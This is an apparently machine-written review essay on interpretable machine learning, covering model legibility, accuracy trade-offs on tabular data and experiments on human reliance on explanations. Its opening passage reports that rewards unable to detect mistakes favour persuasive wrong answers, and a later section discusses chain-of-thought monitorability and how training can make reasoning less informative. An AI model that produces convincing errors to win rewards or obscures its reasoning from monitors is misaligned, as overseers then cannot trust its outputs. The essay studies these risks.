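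The programming result has held up better. The experiment also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general risk, which they say has already appeared in commercial systems that learn from users' reactions. Together, the experiments show that a reward that cannot detect mistakes can favour persuasive ones, but not how often this happens when the judges have the information they need.

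### Liking an answer, checking it and learning where it came from

People may like an answer that is hard to check. An invented statistic, for example, can win approval because the reader has no way to look it up. Even an answer people can check may not show how the model reached it, since a translator's proof can be easy to check when the solver guessed. A checkable proof may be enough for someone who only needs the answer to one problem. But someone who wants to know whether the model will also be right on the next problem needs to know how it reached the answer, and none of the rewards described above tests for that. Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

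Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text that might help people judge an answer. They showed high-school graduates answers to difficult science and maths problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
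|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning was also persuasive but not informative. The results in the table are more favourable, since people shown the full reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, a gap of seven percentage points in wrong answers accepted is only about seven judgements. People rated the reasoning and summaries of it as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

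### How readable is the reasoning of recent models?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how easily a person could follow this reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. All four scored above 99%.

Using a stricter test in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found that more accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was slightly less useful to weaker models. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, gave two much weaker models longer and longer portions of each piece, and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem correctly. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came 11th on this test.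 Its sentences may be clear, but its concise reasoning probably skips steps that a weaker reader needs. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first on the test and third for accuracy, so a model can do well on both.

The weaker models' results depend partly on their own abilities and on the type of task, as *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) also found. Roytburg and colleagues therefore tested whether more useful reasoning was also easier to check. They had weak models look for wrong solutions and scored them on a scale where 1 means catching every wrong solution with no false alarms. On maths problems that most of the models had failed, the checkers averaged 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's. When the team planted the errors itself, which made the difficulty more equal, the gap narrowed to 0.90 against 0.83. On graduate-level science questions, more useful reasoning was no easier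 to check once the team accounted for its length, probably because the weak models didn't know the relevant facts.

The team also scored the reasoning with three reward models of the kind developers use in training. Among correct solutions, the scores were almost unrelated to how useful the reasoning was to a weaker model, so training on them would do little to make reasoning more legible.

Neither group tested people, who may need different steps from the ones a weak language model needs. People couldn't do the test with many commercial models, because the developers show only a summary of the reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned in 2026 that future systems may not reason in text at all.

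## How much accuracy does an understandable model cost?

Prover-verifier training at first made solutions legible but much less accurate, and a different design later recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Some researchers think models that a person can read in full are inevitably less accurate, while others think the loss is usually too small to matter. The loss depends on the data, the kind of model, and what counts as understandable.

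### What a restriction must cost

Restricting the choice to models that a given reader can understand either raises the lowest achievable training error or leaves it the same. It cannot lower that error, because those models were all under consideration already.

Requiring a model to be understandable can raise or lower its error on new cases. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) divide this error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which more data cannot reduce. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. A larger class has more ways to fit chance patterns in the data, so it often has a higher estimation error.

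In this invented example, estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a common rate in the theory:

| Examples | Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All models | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Understandable models | 11% | 1% | 12% |
| 100,000 | All models | 8% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| 100,000 | Understandable models | 11% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

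With 1,000 examples, the restriction improves held-out accuracy by two percentage points. With 100,000, it costs 2.5 points.

Approximation error also depends on which kinds of understandable model are allowed. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open. A model that adds up a score for each valve can classify at most three of the four open/closed combinations correctly, but a tree with three questions can classify all four, so requiring a small tree would not reduce accuracy here.

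Restricting the class of models is most likely to reduce accuracy when a black box can be almost perfect. The usual upper limit on estimation error is proportional to √(C/m), where C measures how flexible the class is and m is the number of examples. If the best model in the class makes almost no errors, the limit can be proportional to C/m, which is much smaller. With 10,000 examples, the limit would be 0.04 for a flexible class with C = 400 and an almost perfect best model, and 0.10 for a restricted class with C = 100 and a less accurate best model. These figures leave out the constants, and real errors could be far lower, but they show that a simpler class doesn't always have the advantage on limited data.

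Understandable models can also take more computing to learn. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)". No efficient general method can find a short rule like this from examples, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The same rule can be rewritten as eight conditions that must all hold, such as "a or c or e". A computer can learn rules in this longer form efficiently, but with 20 yes-or-no features it has to consider 64,000 possible conditions, and the result may be very hard to read. In practice, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

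### Why a simple model may be among the accurate ones

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. He also pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the second observation undermines the first, because if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

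Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ}.

L is the average loss on the training examples, f\* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. If the best model has a training error of 10% and θ is two percentage points, the set contains every model in F with a training error of up to 12%. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that, in these terms, accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set contains no interpretable model.

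The share of F that falls within the set is the Rashomon ratio. Semenova and colleagues illustrate its importance with a class of 100,000 models, 1% of which are good. If the simple models were a random sample of 526 from this class, the chance that at least one was good would be above 99%. If only 0.1% of the class were good, the sample would need to be about ten times as large. Real simple models are not a random sample, so the team also gives an argument that does not need one:

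1. Assume that every good complex model has a simple neighbour, a simple model whose predictions differ from its own by at most a small distance δ.
2. Assume that the loss is smooth, so a small change in predictions causes only a small change in loss.
3. Then the simple neighbour of a good model is nearly as good. If the best loss is 0.10 and moving to the neighbour adds at most 0.015, the neighbour is within a margin of 0.02.
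4. A large Rashomon set has room for many good models that are far apart. Each has its own simple neighbour, so the set contains many simple models.

Noise makes a large set of near-best models more likely. Noise here means that two cases with identical features can have different outcomes, as when one of two similar borrowers repays and the other loses their job. In Rudin's account, noise makes complex models do worse on new data, which pushes the analyst towards a simpler class of models. A larger share of that class is then close to the best, so even simpler models are likely to be good enough. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports the last step with a proof that, under certain assumptions about the features and leaves, the Rashomon ratio (this share) is larger for shallower trees. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that a large set also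 tends to occur when the outcome classes are far apart, since many different boundaries can then separate them.

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and interpretability partly because he was comparing black boxes with the wrong simple models. A linear model forces a criminal's risk of reoffending to change by the same amount with every year of age, when the risk should fall and then level off. Breiman's tree-building method, CART, chose splits by rules of thumb, because computers in 1984 could not search for the best small tree. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but the B was for the trees CART built, and CART may have missed better ones.

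Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records included dispatchers' notes and details of cables dating back to the 1880s, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Because the engineers could follow the simple model, they could point out problems with the data, and fixing these improved accuracy. The statistical theory leaves out this benefit because it treats the data as fixed. The clinicians improved a kidney-injury model in the same way when they noticed that an AI agent had ignored the type of surgery.

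### Where the argument can fail

The argument depends mainly on the assumption about simple neighbours. If the best complex model has a close enough simple neighbour, a good simple model exists whether or not the rest of the set is large. But the assumption is demanding. A tree divides the data into regions and makes one prediction for each. For one standard way of dividing the data, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of regions and d is the number of features. Halving it takes four times as many regions with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. A tree that adapts its regions to the data may need far fewer, but the general guarantee does not ensure that the tree will be small enough to fit on a page.

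In these theorems, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class. Participants in the alien experiments found some small rule sets much harder to read than others, so proving that a simple model exists doesn't prove that an understandable one does.

The choice of F is easy to overlook. A program called TreeFARMS can list every sparse tree that is nearly as good as the best sparse tree. There might be a million of them, but if a boosted model is three points more accurate than the best tree, choosing any of them loses at least three points of accuracy. A large Rashomon set of trees shows that there are many good trees to choose from, but showing that using a tree loses no accuracy requires a comparison with the black box.

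Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether a simple model is close to the best on all future data. As an indirect test, they suggest running several standard methods to see whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. In their experiments on 52 data sets, similar performance across methods tended to occur alongside large Rashomon sets and accurate simple models. But *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* acknowledges that problems with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct, even though most real tabular data sets seem to have large ones.

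Photographs, sound and text are the clearest exceptions. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike a column such as blood pressure in a hospital's table, so a model has to build useful features before it can predict anything. These problems also have little noise in Rudin's sense, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language. Making such networks more readable can take far more computing, as with the weight-sparse transformers that needed at least 100 times as much as dense ones.

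### What recent comparisons on tables show

Most of the dispute is therefore about tables. Four kinds of model matter here:

- **Additive models** add up a separate curve for each feature, so a reader can inspect one graph at a time. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are a popular version that also includes some combined effects of two features.
- **Small trees** make each prediction with a few questions.
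- **Boosted trees**, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, add up many trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
- **Tabular foundation models**, such as TabPFN, are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, usually artificial ones. They read the labelled examples in a new table and predict the missing labels without further training.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen data sets. One of the benchmark's scores is improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as

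(method's error − lowest error of any method) / method's error.

A method's improvability is the percentage by which its error would have to fall to match the best method's, so an error of 0.10 against a best of 0.08 gives 20%. Averaged over the data sets, improvability was 14.4% for EBMs, 9.1% for XGBoost, 8.3% for LightGBM and 7.6% for CatBoost, after the team had tuned each method and combined several versions of it. This means the EBMs' errors were roughly 6% to 8% higher than those of the boosted trees. If error means one minus AUC, an EBM would have an AUC of about 0.893 where a boosted model had 0.90. Many users would accept that loss for a model they can inspect.

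Linear models lose more accuracy. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from BeyondArena, a larger benchmark that includes harder tests such as predicting later cases from earlier ones. The table shows average improvability, where lower is better.

| Method | Predicting a number (44 data sets) | Predicting a category (98 data sets) | All 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24.5% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
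| XGBoost | 10.3% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| LightGBM | 7.9% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 5.9% | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 3.5% | 9.7% | 7.8% |

By the same rough conversion, linear models' errors were about 22% higher than LightGBM's when predicting numbers and 14% higher when predicting categories. LightGBM's errors were about 12% higher overall than those of Kumo-Tabular, the best foundation model.

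The linear models look better by rank than by improvability. When predicting categories, they beat a slightly larger share of their rivals than tuned random forests did, but their improvability was worse, at 31.0% against 28.1%. They came near the top on some data sets and lost badly on others. Their average loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the loss on a particular data set, which can only be found by trying a linear model on it.

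Foundation models usually score a few points higher than boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 data sets, a difference of 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.047). *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. Boosted trees can also score higher. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on a small diabetes data set (0.842 against 0.828) but worse on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

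These results contradict part of Rudin's case. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Such networks now lead the general benchmarks for tabular data, although those averages mix noisy problems with cleaner ones. Whether this counts as a conflict between accuracy and simplicity depends on θ, the margin that defines the Rashomon set. A model 2.6 points behind the best is in the set if the margin is three points, but not if it is one.

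Two gaps in the evidence make it hard to tell how much accuracy a readable model gives up. The first is that *TabArena* combined many versions of each method. An average of 20 additive models may be too complicated to read as a single model, and when predicting categories it may no longer be strictly additive. The reported accuracy is then not that of the model a person would inspect, which is a milder form of the problem with the printed equations from AGENTIC-IMODELS. The second gap is that there is little evidence on small trees. *TabArena* did not include single decision trees. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), they had an average AUC below 0.848, compared with 0.851 for random forests and 0.872 for an earlier TabPFN. That test doesn't show what an optimised small tree, the kind Rudin recommends, would have scored.

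*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared the accuracy of 16 methods on 216 data sets. It included optimised trees but no black boxes, so it measured differences in accuracy between understandable models. For predicting numbers, EBMs did best, but their scores were not significantly different from those of symbolic regression, which produces a single formula. The lasso did about as well as ordinary linear regression, so dropping features did not measurably reduce accuracy. For predicting categories, EBMs again did best and naive Bayes did poorly, but the scores of the remaining methods, including optimised trees, overlapped too much to give a stable order.

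A black box can also help people find a better model that is still readable. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), a foundation model identified four combinations of features to add to an EBM. The new EBM ranked above XGBoost on a collection of regression problems, though TabPFN ranked first.

### The price depends on the measure

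All these comparisons classify a whole family of models as understandable. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give each model a score instead and ask how accuracy changes as the required score changes:

minimise error(m), subject to difficulty(m) ≤ limit.

Solving this for every limit gives a Pareto front, and the price of interpretability is the extra error from moving along it towards easier models. The team measures difficulty with the sum of step-by-step errors described earlier, multiplying the error after step k by γᵏ. A large γ, such as 10, gives later steps more weight, so the measure favours models with few steps. With a small γ, such as 0.5, it favours models that are already accurate after the first few steps, even if the full explanation is long.

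How much accuracy an understandable model gives up depends on how understandability is measured. In the earlier example of predicting a child's age, the most accurate model with two features has an error of 0.25, but its first step, which uses height alone, has an error of 1.13. If the first step must be as accurate as possible, the error is 0.42 after the first step and 0.39 after the second. Both models have two features, so sparsity rates them as equally easy and gives no reason to accept the larger final error. With γ = 1, their difficulties are 1.38 and 0.81, and the easier model's final error is 0.14 higher.

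Bertsimas and colleagues show the same with two trees that classify 50 iris flowers. Both have three questions and a depth of two, and both misclassify two flowers. The first question separates the species fairly well in one tree but leaves many flowers in the wrong group in the other. Counting questions or levels does not distinguish the trees, but the first tree scores better on the step-by-step measure.

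Replacing this proxy with a direct measure can change the price again, as four invented trees show:

| Tree | Accuracy | Nodes | Seconds to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 31 | 14 |
| B | 93% | 9 | 22 |
| C | 91% | 7 | 12 |
| D | 90% | 5 | 15 |

If difficulty means the number of nodes, all four trees are on the Pareto front, because each smaller tree is less accurate. If it means time, only A and C are on the front, because A is both faster and more accurate than B and D.

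Someone who wants at most nine nodes would choose B, which is one point less accurate than A and takes eight seconds longer to use. Choosing D for its size would lose four points and save no time. Someone who wants an answer within 15 seconds can use A, the most accurate tree. C, the fastest, is only two seconds faster than A and three points less accurate. A can be larger than B yet faster to use if it settles most cases with one or two familiar questions and B's questions are harder to answer. But if the task were to approve every branch, a person would probably finish B long before A.

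### Searching among equally accurate models

The four-tree example suggests fixing the accuracy first and then using a direct measure to choose within the Rashomon set. Lage and colleagues did something close to this when they timed people on trees from a random pool. With newer tools, a search could work as follows:

1. **Set the margin.** With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 93%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a margin of less than a point would mostly separate models by luck.
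2. **List the candidates.** Computers can now list complete Rashomon sets for sparse trees and additive models, according to *VAR* (2025), but can only sample them for rule lists and neural networks. A sample can differ from the full set, as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) warns, and may miss the most readable model.
3. **Keep different versions of the same predictions.** Two trees can ask different questions and still agree on every case. Choosing the more readable one then has no cost in accuracy at all.
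4. **Test a varied shortlist on people.** Proxies or a language model can narrow down thousands of candidates, and readers' times and correct answers can decide between the rest.
5. **Check the winner on new cases and new readers.** The winner of any large search has probably been lucky on both measures.

The last step matters because small differences in accuracy are unreliable. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared sets of 50 near-equal models for medical images and found that their scores on validation data poorly predicted their scores on test data. Picking the top scorer was therefore largely arbitrary, and choosing a more readable model with a slightly lower score might not reduce accuracy on new cases. The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues is another reason to use new cases, because it applies only if the judgement of what is interpretable doesn't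 depend on the training examples.

Variation between readers limits how finely such a search can distinguish models. Suppose people's average times have a standard deviation of eight seconds. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 16 people per tree for an 80% chance of detecting the eight-second difference between A and B, and about 250 per tree for the two-second difference between A and C. A small study can therefore rule out the trees that are much harder to use, but it can't reliably find the best one.

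If users can choose between models, no single model has to be picked as the best. TimberTrek lets them do this for decision trees, and GAM Changer is a similar tool for additive models. The evidence that choice helps is mostly about preferences, as in the ML-PIE study. The personalised models that Rosenberger and colleagues tested did not improve people's insights.

Choosing by preference is also risky because equally accurate additive models can show different or even contradictory patterns, as Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*. A doctor could pick the graph that matches what they already believe without losing accuracy, but this would not be evidence that the belief is true. The team also found that additive models with very few features can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups of people. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a model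 can get everyone in it wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy, which is within many Rashomon margins. Anyone who offers users a choice of models should therefore first check each model's errors on the groups that matter.

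## Do people judge a model better when they can follow it?

People who give up some accuracy for a model they can read usually expect better decisions. A loan officer who can follow the model should be able to rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same predictions with and without the model's workings. On average, seeing the workings has helped very little, and in some experiments it made people worse at correcting mistakes.

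### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Studies of this question measure several things that are easy to confuse, including trust and reliance. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude, the belief that a model will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the model influences the person's decisions. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by how often people accept a model's advice or how far they move towards it. Someone may distrust a model but still rely on it because their employer expects it.

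Neither measure shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the model where it is right and ignore it where it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right advice in 80 cases out of 100:

| Reader | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80 |
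| Spots most mistakes | 76 | 4 | 80 |

A reader who accepts a model's advice at random can rely on it as often as one who spots most of its mistakes, and the two might also give the same answers on a trust questionnaire. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance.

These labels depend on hindsight. If a person would be right 60% of the time alone, and the advice is right 80% of the time, they do best to accept all of it unless they can tell which advice is wrong. Every wrong answer then counts as overreliance, even though the policy was sensible. An explanation can raise their accuracy above 80% only if it helps them spot some of the 20% that is wrong.

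*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which tested novices. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

### The apartment-price experiments

The most detailed test of readable models comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two features:

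price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version added six more, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions, which made four presentations. The team chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, with one exception near the end. All participants also saw all eight facts about each apartment. Differences in their behaviour therefore had to come from how the team presented the model.

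The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who got no model. After ten practice apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the person's guess at it and u the person's own estimate, then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − u|.

On ten ordinary apartments, people simulated the visible two-feature model best (p < 0.001) and the visible eight-feature model worst, behind even the hidden models. Showing more of a model therefore did not always make it easier to predict.

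Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. Their estimates deviated from the model's predictions by about the same amount with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.5). The team chose a sample size to detect a difference of $50,000, so a smaller one is possible. In the first experiment, people also rated the visible two-feature model's predictions as slightly more likely to be right, by a quarter of a point out of five, but this did not show in their estimates. The difference in ratings was not significant in the second experiment.

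People with a model would have made smaller errors on average if they had always adopted its predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the average errors as $331,000 for people without a model, $232,000 for people with one, and $200,000 for the model alone.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The team also wanted to see whether people would correct a large mistake. They invented an apartment, the twelfth in the test, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at

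$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

An extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms is surely too much, although nobody knows what such an apartment would sell for. People without a model gave lower estimates. Participants with a model stayed too close to its price, and those who could see the coefficients stayed closest. How closely participants followed the model's price differed significantly among the four presentations (F(3, 994) = 4.42, p = 0.004) and between visible and hidden coefficients (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003).

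But the harm was small. Judging by the paper's statistics, people who saw the coefficients moved about $37,000 less from the model's price, or 2.4% of that price. By comparison, individual answers had a standard deviation of nearly $200,000. The second experiment repeated the test on 750 new people, with prices divided by ten to match those in the rest of the United States. Again, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less, by about $7,000 on a price of $150,000 (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

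The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the model's coefficients made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's price, though the team reports that people who saw the coefficients ended up further from the true price.

### Guessing first and getting a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and later revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The team measured

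weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.4. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again had about the same influence (p = 0.205). But for the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients this time corrected the model as well as the others did (p = 0.847).

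In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them got a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Two apartments did, the one from before and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. As before, without a warning, seeing the coefficients made people correct the model's prices less (p < 0.001 for each apartment). With a warning, people corrected both prices more whether or not they saw the coefficients, and the difference between those groups was no longer significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

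Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the coefficients overloaded them with information. Guessing first or reading a warning would draw attention back to the apartment. The researchers also suspected that people who had correctly guessed the model's high price then stuck to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the harm still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step. Overload fits the results, but so does the possibility that people noticed the bathrooms and assumed that a formula with a term for bathrooms had handled them correctly. A warning would help in either case.

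The visible coefficients did help the researchers, who could see that the model added $350,000 to its price estimate for each bathroom and designed the strange apartments to exploit this. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone looking for its faults before release than to someone using it case by case. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee to work with one kind of model, so experts with more at stake might behave differently.

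### What should a search optimise instead?

A search that rewarded models for being easy to simulate, like the one by Lage and colleagues, would have chosen the visible two-feature model. That is the right choice for a field worker who has to calculate predictions by hand, but it would not have improved people's price estimates, and it would have made them slightly worse on the most unusual apartments. If a model is meant to improve decisions, the search should measure those decisions directly.

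For yes-or-no decisions, the measure could be

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is the person's accuracy on those cases, and b is the person's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong. Here are two invented ways of presenting a model that is right 84% of the time:

| Presentation | a | b | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 50% | 87.8% |
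| Persuasive | 97% | 35% | 87.1% |

The joint accuracies are close, but people with the persuasive version miss far more of the model's mistakes. With this model, a one-point rise in the share of correct advice people accept makes up for a drop of more than five points in the share of mistakes they catch. If missing a mistake does more harm than rejecting good advice, the search should give catching mistakes a weight larger than the share of cases the model gets wrong.

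Such a test also needs more of the model's mistakes than a random sample would contain. Lage's team used eight-question quizzes, and a model with 84% accuracy would make only one or two mistakes per quiz. A researcher could include extra mistakes and then use the formula to reweight the results to match the model's actual error rate.

### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

Bansal and colleagues measured this kind of joint accuracy. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI system was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would make them more accurate. To remove this effect, they chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to either answer logic questions from a law-school admission test or judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive. About 100 people completed each version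 of each task, and they learned after every answer whether it was right.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence were right 89% of the time. With the words that most influenced the prediction also highlighted, they scored 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either.

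The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to be wary of the model.

One version of the explanations gave reasons for both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the uncertain predictions, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Even so, 70% of people judging beer reviews called the assistance useful when an expert had written explanations of this kind, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. A search that optimised for this rating would have picked the explanations even though they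 did not significantly improve accuracy.

The explanation itself may also be misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, point out that an explanation can closely match a black box's predictions without revealing its biases. If people's postcodes largely reflect their race, for example, an explanation based on postcode could reproduce most decisions of a model that uses race. The paper's study with domain experts showed that such explanations can lead people to trust a faulty model. A model that people read directly avoids this problem, but the apartment experiments showed that people can also overlook a visible fault.

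### How accuracy affects trust

People respond more consistently to a model's accuracy than to its workings. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had 1,994 people predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, people saw the model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers told some of them that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier cases, and gave others no figure. All the figures were true, because the researchers had trained four models with these accuracies and chosen 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions.

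People switched to the model's answer more often when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Halfway through, they all learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. The stated accuracy then mattered much less, explaining 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1%. Paying people ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

In another of the team's experiments, 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. They followed the model more on the next 20 when this record was better, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. An exploratory analysis suggested that people mostly compared the model's record with their own.

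Adjusting to a model's record is sensible, but people also respond to figures that should not reassure them. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a test in which people tried to detect deceptive reviews. Stating the machine's accuracy increased their trust even when the figure was 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Restating the 50% as a frequency reduced trust by about 10%. However, in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that helping people understand an accuracy figure does not necessarily improve their reliance. People can use an overall figure to estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but not to identify which predictions are wrong.

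Accuracy seems to affect people's trust in a model more than the quality of its explanations does. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), more accurate classifiers always earned more trust than less accurate ones, however faithful their explanations were. People who don't notice that an explanation is unfaithful can't use it to judge the model.

Giving a model feedback can make people think worse of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave a system feedback. On tasks with objectively correct answers, giving feedback lowered their trust and their estimate of the system's accuracy, whether or not the system had improved. Researchers who ask people to help search for a model should therefore have others judge the result.

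### When do explanations reduce overreliance?

Checking advice takes effort, and people may accept it because checking isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice between costs and benefits. In a simplified version, a person checks when

chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking.

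If one piece of advice in five is wrong and catching a mistake earns a dollar, checking a piece of advice earns 20 cents on average, so it is worthwhile if the person values the effort at less than that. An explanation can help by making the check easier.

The experiments supported this account. When the task was hard, people overrelied on the AI less if they saw explanations than if they saw only its prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI too much. A bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance, and people gave up some pay to get an AI system with clearer explanations.

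This is some of the best evidence for optimising understandability, because it links easier explanations to people accepting fewer mistakes. The explanation has to make the answer easier to check, though. Knowing that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom helps people repeat its arithmetic, but they still need to know the housing market to see that the price is wrong. The bonus in the speed-dating experiment may have failed for a similar reason, since people couldn't check the model's guess about a stranger's feelings.

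People may also need feedback on results to learn when to believe an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. That meta-analysis had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along.

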